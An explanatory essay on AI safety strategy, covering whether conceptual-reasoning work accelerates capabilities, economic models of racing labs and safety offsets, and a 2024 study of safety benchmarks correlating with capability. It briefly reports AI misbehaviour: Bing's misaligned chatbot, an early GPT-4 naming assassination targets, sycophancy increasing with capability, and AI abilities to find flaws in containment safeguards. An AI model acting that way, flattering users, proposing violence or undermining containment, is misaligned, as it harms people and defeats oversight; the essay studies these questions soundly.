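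*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* challenges the argument from redundancy more generally, listing as "dangerous" the idea that pushing capabilities matters little if others will soon do similar work. Markets approach efficiency only when competition is heavy and well-informed people work to make them efficient, so a valuable idea may go unused. Critics of selective acceleration can point to the prompt "let's think step by step". It required no large investment and looked like a modest way to get better answers out of existing models, but it worked on all sorts of problems and encouraged the development of today's reasoning models.

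Redundancy reduces the benefit as well as the danger, and companies may already be improving conceptual reasoning. The index that Cooper and colleagues built gives some reason to think so. It combines three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against 560 short position texts, as experts have done | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that are consistent with one another | 20% |
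| DTBench | Answer 407 questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice | 20% |

By August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the argument-rating test, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. The ceiling is below 100 mainly because the human experts disagree with one another. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the test to start saturating about a year later. Companies therefore seem to be improving at least this kind of conceptual reasoning as part of their normal work.

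Defenders can still argue that improving conceptual reasoning a few months early matters a lot, since the plan for a handoff depends on leads of a few months. That is fair, but critics can reply that if general capability also arrives a few months early, the lost preparation time matters a lot too.

Defenders do worry about improving abilities that would help an AI take over but are very different from anything companies are trying to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. Nobody else is working to improve these abilities, so an outsider who did would add to the risk. This complicates the proposal because a good alignment researcher has to think carefully about how safeguards fail.

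### Whether one skill can rise alone

Critics think defenders make three claims that are hard to reconcile. Defenders say conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, admit that it overlaps with general capability, and answer worries about faster progress by saying companies have already found the easy improvements in general capability. If conceptual reasoning is largely general, those claims conflict, so either it is not so easy to improve or the work may not be harmless.

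One defender accepts all three claims but denies that they conflict. The defender rejects a stronger version of the second claim, that the overlap is so large that nobody can improve conceptual reasoning much without also improving everything else. The defender compares it to teaching a model Ainu, a language with few living speakers. Debating ethics in Ainu takes nearly all the same abilities as debating ethics in English. But because the model lacks only the language, an Ainu speaker could make it much better at debating in Ainu without making it any better in English.

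Suppose that a model's skill at philosophy is g + p and its skill at AI research is g + r, where g is the ability that the two skills share. Training a model on recordings of philosophers' discussions might raise mostly p. A new general method for reasoning without right answers would raise g, and so both skills. The critics' challenge therefore applies to the general method but not necessarily to the recordings. Some defenders accept roughly this conclusion, and would rather make datasets and adapt existing methods than invent new ones.

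Moral philosophy may be a good candidate for this treatment, because a model can't learn what it ought to value just by getting better at predicting experiments. Strategy is a worse candidate. Thinking several moves ahead under uncertainty is useful to safety researchers, laboratories and misaligned AIs alike, so most of what improves it is probably part of g.

One critic expects the main point of disagreement to be whether anyone can raise a narrow capability on its own. This critic would reconsider if someone did this in a language model without a general mechanism that others could use for different skills. The defender who gave the Ainu example doubts that training on one kind of task usually carries over very far, but doesn't base the decision to do this work on that doubt. This defender worries little about speeding up general progress, mainly because companies already push it so hard.

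Some evidence suggests that the skills don't always improve together. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, asked models to rate critiques of philosophical and other arguments, and compared their rankings with a human expert's. More capable models tended to do better. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. But turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons for longer before answering, made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

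If they are right, a model can improve a lot at mathematics without improving much at philosophy. But the models also wrote out their reasoning when the thinking mode was off, so the experiment only compared two ways of reasoning. It also provides little evidence about transfer from philosophy to AI research, which is what critics fear. The 2026 index provides another hint, since Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' models on many other tests but not on this one.

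Models that rank highly on one benchmark usually rank highly on others. The research group Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 benchmarks. This fits the critics' view, but the correlation may only reflect companies' efforts to improve everything at once. It can't show what would happen if somebody set out to improve one thing.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on a few hundred critiques that experts had rated. On critiques it hadn't seen, the model closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. In one test set, the share of worthless AI-written critiques that it gave near-perfect scores fell from 29% to zero. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised a style of writing.

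This result supports the claim that conceptual judgement is easy to improve, at least in a small model. It doesn't show that the improvement is narrow, because the researchers didn't report testing whether the model also got better at AI research. Much of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques, and a model that can do that may still be unable to produce good arguments.

Researchers could next train one copy of a model on conceptual reasoning and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then compare how well the two copies write new arguments about alignment and how well they do AI research, including choosing between projects before the results are in. If the first copy became much better at the alignment arguments but no better than the second at AI research, and this held for larger models too, defenders could provide most of the example that critics want. If it improved at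 both, critics would be right that the two skills overlap.

Researchers need to test separately the concern that companies will copy the technique. They could give the training recipe to a team whose only goal is to make models better at AI research, and measure how much the models improve. If the recipe works there too, publishing it could speed up general AI progress, even though the original model was good only at philosophy.

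## Models of how safer systems can raise total risk

A system that fails less often can still do more harm in total, because harm also depends on how much people use it and how much damage each failure does. Suppose customers give an AI bookkeeper a million tasks a year. It gets 2% of them wrong and each mistake costs $100, so the mistakes cost $2 million a year. A new version gets only 1% wrong, so customers trust it more and give it three million tasks a year, including bigger accounts that raise the average cost of a mistake to $200. Its 30,000 mistakes a year cost $6 million, so total harm has tripled even though the failure rate has halved.

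Total harm falls only if the failure rate drops by a larger factor than the combined increase in uses and harm per failure. Here the combined increase is sixfold, so the bookkeeper's failure rate must fall from 2% to below about 0.33%. A safety test could accurately measure an improvement from 2% to 1%, but it couldn't show whether that was enough to reduce total harm.

The example leaves out whoever did the extra two million tasks before. If people did them and made mistakes costing more than $4 million a year, the new version lowers the total. This argument can be a good defence of wider use when the harm is ordinary error. It is weaker for misuse and loss of control, because handing more work to AI can create dangers that the old way didn't have.

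More elaborate models also include how companies, governments and whole economies respond. Their results follow from assumptions rather than observations, and changing an assumption can reverse the result.

### The condition for risk to fall

Research often improves safety and capability together. Suppose a project adds ΔS units of safety and ΔC units of capability. If each unit of safety removes *a* units of risk and each unit of capability adds *b*, then for small changes, risk changes by *b*ΔC − *a*ΔS. The project lowers risk only if ΔS/ΔC is greater than *b*/*a*.

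For example, suppose a unit of capability adds three times as much risk as a unit of safety removes. A project then lowers risk only if its safety gain is more than three times its capability gain. Two projects each raise safety by 12 units, but one raises capability by 2 units and the other by 6. The first lowers risk and the second raises it, although both teams can report the same safety gain. A safety score is at best an estimate of ΔS. To know the effect on risk, we also need to estimate the capability gain and the marginal effects of safety and capability.

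These marginal effects change over time. Slightly better programming adds little danger to a model that can barely write a working script, but it could add a lot to one that can nearly break into a power grid. Where capability helps defenders more than attackers, *b* may be negative, so a project that improves both safety and capability lowers risk whatever the ratio. People who defend capability research as safety work implicitly claim that *b* is small or negative, and a higher safety score is not evidence for that.

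In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) state a similar condition in words. They want society to aim for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on potentially dangerous capabilities, and warn that some alignment work could lower that ratio. A safer and more useful model brings in revenue and can help researchers build its successor. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may also attract people who want to build it. Guest and colleagues think some of these effects may be small because many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

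Improving the ratio isn't enough if it stays below the break-even value. If the ratio rises from 1 to 2 when the break-even value is 3, risk still goes up, but more slowly for each unit of capability.

### The dangerous valley and the harmful operator

Safety improvements can lead customers to use a system more, as the bookkeeper's did, and can also lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. David Krueger's "ditch of danger" is the same idea.

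In a hypothetical example, a developer expects to earn $10 billion from releasing a system but would lose $20 billion, everything it has, in a catastrophe. Society would gain $30 billion from the system but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. The developer therefore expects to profit from a release if the probability of catastrophe is below 50%, while society expects to benefit only if it is below 3%. At 60%, the developer does not release the system, and nobody is hurt. If safety researchers reduce the risk to 20%, the developer releases it, and society's expected net loss is $170 billion. If they reduce the risk to 1%, society's expected net gain is $20 billion.

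The middle step does harm even though it improves safety and leads toward a good result. Whether the research was worthwhile depends partly on whether anyone carries it further before the release. The valley exists because the developer bears far less of the loss than of the gain. A regulator who could refuse a licence at 20% risk would remove most of the problem, which is why Guest and colleagues recommend licensing. The example assumes that the developer knows the risk. A developer who wrongly believes it is 1% may enter the valley without noticing.

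Safety work can contribute to that mistake by making a system look better than it is. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved in strikingly misaligned ways in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used known training methods to make this less obvious, though the same methods might not have worked on stronger models. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode made more people aware of the problem without causing much harm.

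A different problem arises when the operator wants to do harm. Suppose a secret police force wants to use AI to watch dissidents, but its system often misidentifies people and sometimes leaks the files. Research that makes the system do what its operator intends would remove those obstacles, and the system would score higher on a test of whether it follows instructions. Ordinary misuse is different because the user is not the developer. If a swindler uses ChatGPT, a model that follows OpenAI's wishes more closely is more likely to refuse to help.

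That protection disappears if the swindler can retrain the model. Guest and colleagues cite research in which retraining cost only hundreds of dollars for someone who had the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The protection also depends on what the developer trains the model to do. An early version of GPT-4 had been trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them.

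Guest and colleagues do not estimate how often any of these problems makes safety work harmful on balance. They still call alignment efforts "extremely valuable" and expect that governments and charities can manage the side effects. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, they advise favouring work that lowers large-scale risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness.

### Faster racing in response to safety

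Developers can also respond to better safety research by developing AI faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three laboratories that compete during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

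In Gan's model, danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A laboratory that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers risk. But delay also reduces a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the stakes of all of them.

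Each laboratory therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard *H*, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An industry under a common rule would accept another month of delay if it lowered *H* by at least the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories this is about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

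As a result, the racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would finish in 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe.

Gan then raises the share of computing power that every laboratory must devote to safety. At 10%, the laboratories increase capability research from 50% to 58.9% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 67.5%. At 25%, they put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers, but the probability still falls to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

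Gan measures the offset more directly in another test by making each month of safety research yield more knowledge without changing how much laboratories spend on it. When safety research has already removed more of the danger, another month of delay removes less, so the laboratories speed up.

| Yield of safety research | Probability of catastrophe at the old pace | Probability after laboratories speed up | Share of the gain given back |
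|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 75.0% | None |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

At these higher yields, faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Better safety research still makes the world in this model much safer, though by less than an estimate that ignored racing would suggest. Total risk would rise only if faster racing offset more than 100% of the gain.

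The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes them spend half. If the starting probability of catastrophe is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

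An even more important assumption for safety via capabilities is that safety research in this race produces only safety knowledge. A project that also made the models more capable would speed up the laboratories even if their spending stayed the same, so we can't take the partial offset as reassurance about such a project.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also considers this possibility, but without a race. In its model, a regulator controls one laboratory and sets its spending. If the regulator moves enough computing power from customers to safety research to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%, and keeps capability research at 50%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers it to 51%. The laboratory can't speed up in response, so none of the gain is lost.

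Gan also has the regulator fix the spending shares before knowing how safety research works, and tests 13 ways it might work. In ten of them, safety work doesn't advance capability, and the fixed choice is almost as good as an informed one. In the other three it does, and in the main case the regulator's ignorance can raise catastrophe risk by 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would remove this increase, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

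The loss is a missed opportunity, because faster capability progress lowers costs for customers and an informed regulator would use the saving to increase safety. A company in a race could use the same saving to move faster. Whether a capability side effect helps or hurts therefore depends a good deal on who decides how the saving is used.

### Growth that pays for safety

Some economists are more hopeful about progress. In their models, people care less about buying more things and more about staying alive as they get richer, so they give up some growth for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and finds it in two earlier models. In Charles Jones's 2016 model, inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. Growth competes with safety for inventors but isn't harmful in itself. Aschenbrenner, in 2020, assumed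 that larger economies face more danger each year, and still found that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by making the pivot happen sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set out the argument more fully. In their main model, technology *A* sets how much society could consume, and society chooses the fraction *x* that it does consume. The yearly danger of catastrophe is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, with β greater than α, so a society that put all its new wealth into safety could lower the danger. A poor society consumes everything it can, and danger rises with technology. Later, it gives up more and more consumption for safety, and danger falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

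The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The best policy balances the benefit of consuming 1% more against the added chance of losing the whole future. If γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a fixed limit. Society therefore tolerates less and less danger, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the danger doesn't fall fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

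In one simulation, with γ at 1.5 and growth at 2% a year, existential risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

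This mostly concerns an acceleration of all technology together, so it supports speeding up AI for safety's sake less than it may seem to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up. Danger in year *t* is *A* × (1 + *t*)^(−2), where *A* is the level of that other technology. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the danger adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. With faster growth, like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Capability research that leaves safety measures on their old schedule looks more like this counterexample than like balanced growth.

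The argument also works best when the danger comes from living with a technology, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If it comes from each new invention, progress is more like Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the risk of each pull, and stopping would be safest. Speeding up could raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how risks combine when inventions arrive together and how society responds.

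The best timing is the opposite in Gan's model of a single laboratory, where the computing power devoted to safety, relative to customer use, is highest at the start. This is partly because Gan values a unit of services equally at every date, while in the growth models additional consumption is worth less as people get richer. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, so little danger remains for late safety knowledge to reduce. In addition, a given share of computing power produces the same amount of safety learning even as total computing power grows, so waiting doesn't make safety research more productive.

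Jones has also applied this kind of reasoning to AI. *The AI Dilemma* (2024) considers when society should continue rapid AI progress despite a risk of extinction, and when it should stop. According to slides by Jones (2025), people would accept a one-time 33% risk that AI kills everyone in return for much faster growth if γ is 1, but only 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3. If AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, they might accept 25% even with γ at 3. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers.

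These results make the growth argument hard to use as a justification for racing ahead. Richer societies buy enough safety only if γ is above 1, but people with γ at 2 or more would refuse most gambles on AI unless it also saved a great many lives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technology, since growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

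They also assume in their main results that governments choose the best policy, and concede that bad enough policy could reverse the conclusion. One commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may fund dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of coordination could prevent the turn towards safety. That turn could also fail if the values of powerful AI systems are fixed before anyone recognises that growth is dangerous.

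Gan's racing laboratories are an example of such a failure, since each would refuse a delay that would benefit them all. Wealth also has much less time to change anybody's priorities in Gan's race, which lasts 18 months, than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where the danger begins to fall after about 25 years.

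## The 2024 study of safety benchmarks and general capability

Formal models can show how far safety must improve for each gain in capability, but not how closely the two go together in real AI systems. To find out, Ren and colleagues gave dozens of AI models safety benchmarks and ordinary tests of ability, and checked whether the models that looked safest were simply the most capable. In the version they published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they argue that safety research should prioritise measures that don't closely follow scale, meaning model size and the computing power used in training.

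All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The main sample is 26 open chat models, including Llama 3, Mixtral and Falcon. The researchers also analysed 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but have mostly had no further training as assistants. They left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. They scored one closed model, GPT-4o, separately, and it was clearly ahead of every open model in the sample. The best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o, so the figures describe an early generation of models, although anyone can apply the method to newer ones.

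### From test scores to a correlation

The method starts with a matrix of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests. These include MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. Because some tests are harder than others, the researchers rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of +1 then means a model is one standard deviation above the average for that test.

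They then look for a single scale that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Suppose there were only two tests, one in maths and one in medicine, and each model were a point on a graph. If models that do well in maths also tend to do well in medicine, the points form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, which is called the first principal component. The same idea applies to 12 tests, where the cloud has 12 dimensions.

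Among the chat models, this one direction accounts for 70.8% of the variance, or total spread, in the scores, so these models differ mostly in how strong they are overall. The other 29.2% reflects more particular strengths, such as being better at maths than expected from a model's other results.

A model's capability score is its position along this direction, calculated as the sum of *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ over all 12 tests, where *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test in the first principal component. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest score, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model had the lowest, at −7.56. The scores can only be used to compare models within the sample.

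Some of the researchers summarised the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), where a reader asked why they hadn't simply averaged the 12 scores. The co-author adamk answered that the principal component gives more weight to tests that separate the models better, but suspected that an average would lead to very similar conclusions.

The last step compares the models' capability scores with their scores on each safety benchmark using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference in rank for each model and *n* is the number of models. This gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8,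 which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

The researchers use two comparisons to judge what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability tests in the study have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark in this range is about as closely correlated with general capability as one capability test is with another. The researchers call any correlation below 40% low.

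The study repeated the analysis using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in place of the capability score. For many models, compute had to be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. The results were mostly similar because compute and capability are closely correlated (96.5% among the base models).

### What rose and fell with capability

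Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be highly correlated with capability. These are some of the main results for chat models:

| Relation to capability | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| High | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| High | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
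| High | MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| High | GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Low | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Low | CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Low | RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Low | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
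| Negative | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Negative | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Negative | WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The researchers orient every score so that higher means safer. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to score as safer, and a negative one means they tend to score as less safe. The correlation was negative on the sycophancy test, for example, where more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

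A benchmark that correlates negatively with capability can still be good. If anything, it is harder to misuse, because a developer can't raise the score just by building a more capable model. The clearest case is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Ren and colleagues invert the result, so a model loses marks for every correct answer. Models that are good at other exams also answer these questions well, so the strong negative correlation is unsurprising.

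Broadly, the models that scored better on truthfulness and ethics also had more of the knowledge WMDP tests for, which could help someone build a weapon. This is the study's most direct evidence that capability can improve one safety property while making another worse. But WMDP measures only this knowledge, not whether a model would share it with a stranger or how much harm would follow if it did.

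Tests with similar names sometimes gave opposite results. BBQ asks about short stories in which a stereotype suggests an answer. In the ambiguous version, the story might mention an old man and a young man without revealing which one couldn't work the phone, and the model should answer that it can't tell. In the unambiguous version, the story gives the answer, so the question tests reading comprehension. Scores on the ambiguous version had a correlation of −37.3% with general capability, compared with 76.8% for the unambiguous version.

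TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depended on how answers were scored. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation between truthfulness and capability was only 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative. A weak model can avoid saying anything false by replying "I have no comment", so part of what capability adds is the ability to give answers that are both true and informative.

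### How the Brier score rewards accuracy

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the clearest example of how a safety score can end up measuring capability. People who rely on an AI system need it to be well calibrated so they know when to check its answers.

The Brier score is a common way to measure this, and lower is better. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose model A gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B gives every answer 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. Its score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098.

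Model B therefore looks much better, although only model A is calibrated. This happens because the score has two parts. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score equals (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first part is the calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, shrinks as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
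|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Lowering model B's confidence to 90% would make it perfectly calibrated but improve its Brier score by only 0.0081. Raising model A's accuracy to 90% while keeping it calibrated would improve its score by 0.15, more than 18 times as much. A developer who wants a better Brier score can therefore gain far more by improving accuracy than by improving calibration.

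For chat models answering MMLU questions, the correlation between the Brier score and accuracy was 95.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error instead, which is the square root of the average calibration term and leaves out refinement. Its correlation with accuracy was only 20.1%. Both figures use accuracy on MMLU itself, not the capability score. The advantage was smaller on two other tests, where the correlations were 38.6% and 47.9%, but RMS calibration error was still much less correlated with accuracy than the Brier score was.

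### Comparing methods on one model

The Brier score works reasonably well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. When model B lowers its confidence from 99% to 90%, its accuracy doesn't change, so the whole improvement comes from calibration. Many of the benchmarks that correlate highly with general capability also work for this kind of comparison. If a new training method improves a model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable in general, a correlation across 26 other models is no reason to dismiss the result.

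Ren and colleagues agree that this would help, but they don't trust people to keep to it. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise it in the easiest way. Early research on whether image classifiers could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually abandoned them. BBQ's creators clearly presented its unambiguous questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the unambiguous questions as a sign of safety anyway.

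The 2024 study also mentions that the norm of holding capability fixed has held up better among researchers who study how to detect unfamiliar inputs, since they commonly compare their methods on the same model. So the problem is probably worst in product announcements, where a company wants to show that its new model is better than the old one. Comparing two different models can't hold capability fixed, so a benchmark that controls for capability by design is much safer for that use than a convention about how to use benchmarks.

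### Three sources of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues suggest three ways in which capability research comes to be treated as safety research. The first, which they call "safety by association", is that people assume work is relevant to safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. The same paper might look like ordinary capability research with a different introduction and list of authors. The second is public relations, since companies under pressure from the public or regulators have a reason to report whichever safety scores went up. The third is competition for grants, which encourages researchers to describe their work as safety research when most of the advance is in capability.

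All three are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how common they are. Its correlations show that developers could easily pass off capability gains as safety progress, and the BBQ example shows one company reporting an unsuitable score. Neither shows how much safety funding or effort has gone to capability research.

### The advice from the "bitter lesson"

The researchers base their advice on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Looking back on 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, 2025). Available computing power keeps growing, so methods that can use more of it tend to outperform methods designed to get more out of a fixed amount.

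Applied to safety, the lesson supports their advice to leave problems that already improve with scale to scaling, and to work on those that stay the same or get worse, such as sycophancy in the 2024 sample. In the forum post, adamk and colleagues add that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, little computing power may be available for safety, and that using it on goals "roughly equivalent to maximizing intelligence" would be a mistake.

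The 2024 study recommends that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability, and it encourages benchmarks with low correlations. These recommendations cover tests whose scores researchers try to raise, but not diagnostic tests, which check whether a model has reached some threshold of ability and can be useful even if their scores correlate strongly with capability.

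A low correlation with capability is only a first requirement, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation close to zero, but it would not measure safety.

The researchers' long-term hope is to find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If every developer adopted a method that made larger models harder to trick, resistance to tricks would begin to rise with capability, and researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation between safety and capability could therefore be a sign that safety research had succeeded. *The Sweet Lesson*, a later forum post, takes up this idea and argues that solutions to safety problems should themselves get better with more computing power. For example, a longer debate between AI systems should make people more confident in the answer.

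### What a high correlation can mean

The advice depends on why the correlation is high, which the correlation alone can't show. Scale may be solving the problem, in which case safety researchers can leave it alone. Or the benchmark may be missing the part of the problem that scale doesn't solve, in which case they need a better test, and leaving the problem alone could be dangerous.

Ren and colleagues say that scale will probably fix a problem if a benchmark highly correlated with capability "meaningfully captures" it. The forum post warns that such a benchmark may miss ways a safety property could diverge from capability.

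Oversight is a good example of the second possibility, because tests such as GPQA reward correct answers and don't check whether people can catch a model that is deceiving them. Ren and colleagues criticise these tests and also say that many oversight methods tend to be "repackaged approaches" to improving general capability. Their data don't show this, because they measured the benchmarks and not the methods, and a researcher may test a good method for catching deception with a poor benchmark.

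The two versions of BBQ illustrate the same danger. Someone who looked only at the unambiguous questions might conclude that research on bias was really research on capability, while the ambiguous questions suggest the opposite. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that benchmarks for the same safety concept may disagree because they define it differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, warns that a benchmark may be only loosely connected to real-world harm. For instance, halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

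Even if scale is solving a problem, a correlation doesn't show how fast. Suppose several models score between 50 and 52 out of 100 on a safety test, in exactly the order of their capability. The correlation is 100%, but scaling has barely helped. Nostalgebraist raised a version of this issue in a comment on the forum post, saying that a score is only useful for safetywashing if it rises a lot when capability rises. Adamk largely agreed. If the models all score about the same, a safety method that lifts one of them to 70 will stand out, whatever the correlation.

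The speed also matters because people use models before the next generation arrives. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous answers today, a safer one released in three years won't help the people using it now. Leaving a problem to scale makes most sense for researchers concerned mainly with future systems, and much less for people responsible for a system already in use.

Another commenter, shash42, doubted that the correlations reveal much about the benchmarks. More capable models usually come out later, and developers may have given them more safety training, so a safety score could rise with capability without depending on it. Someone could also make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing which models to include. Adamk accepted that the correlations don't prove cause and effect, and suggested calculating them separately for groups of models with similar training. He presented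 the correlations as a practical starting point for finding out which problems will persist with scale.

The results for base models partly answer shash42. These models have had little or no safety training, yet the correlation was 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 70.3% for ETHICS and 80.4% for GPQA. Later safety training therefore can't explain most of the high correlations, but it does seem to matter on other benchmarks. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), the correlation was −79.2% for base models and only −31.4% for chat models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models.

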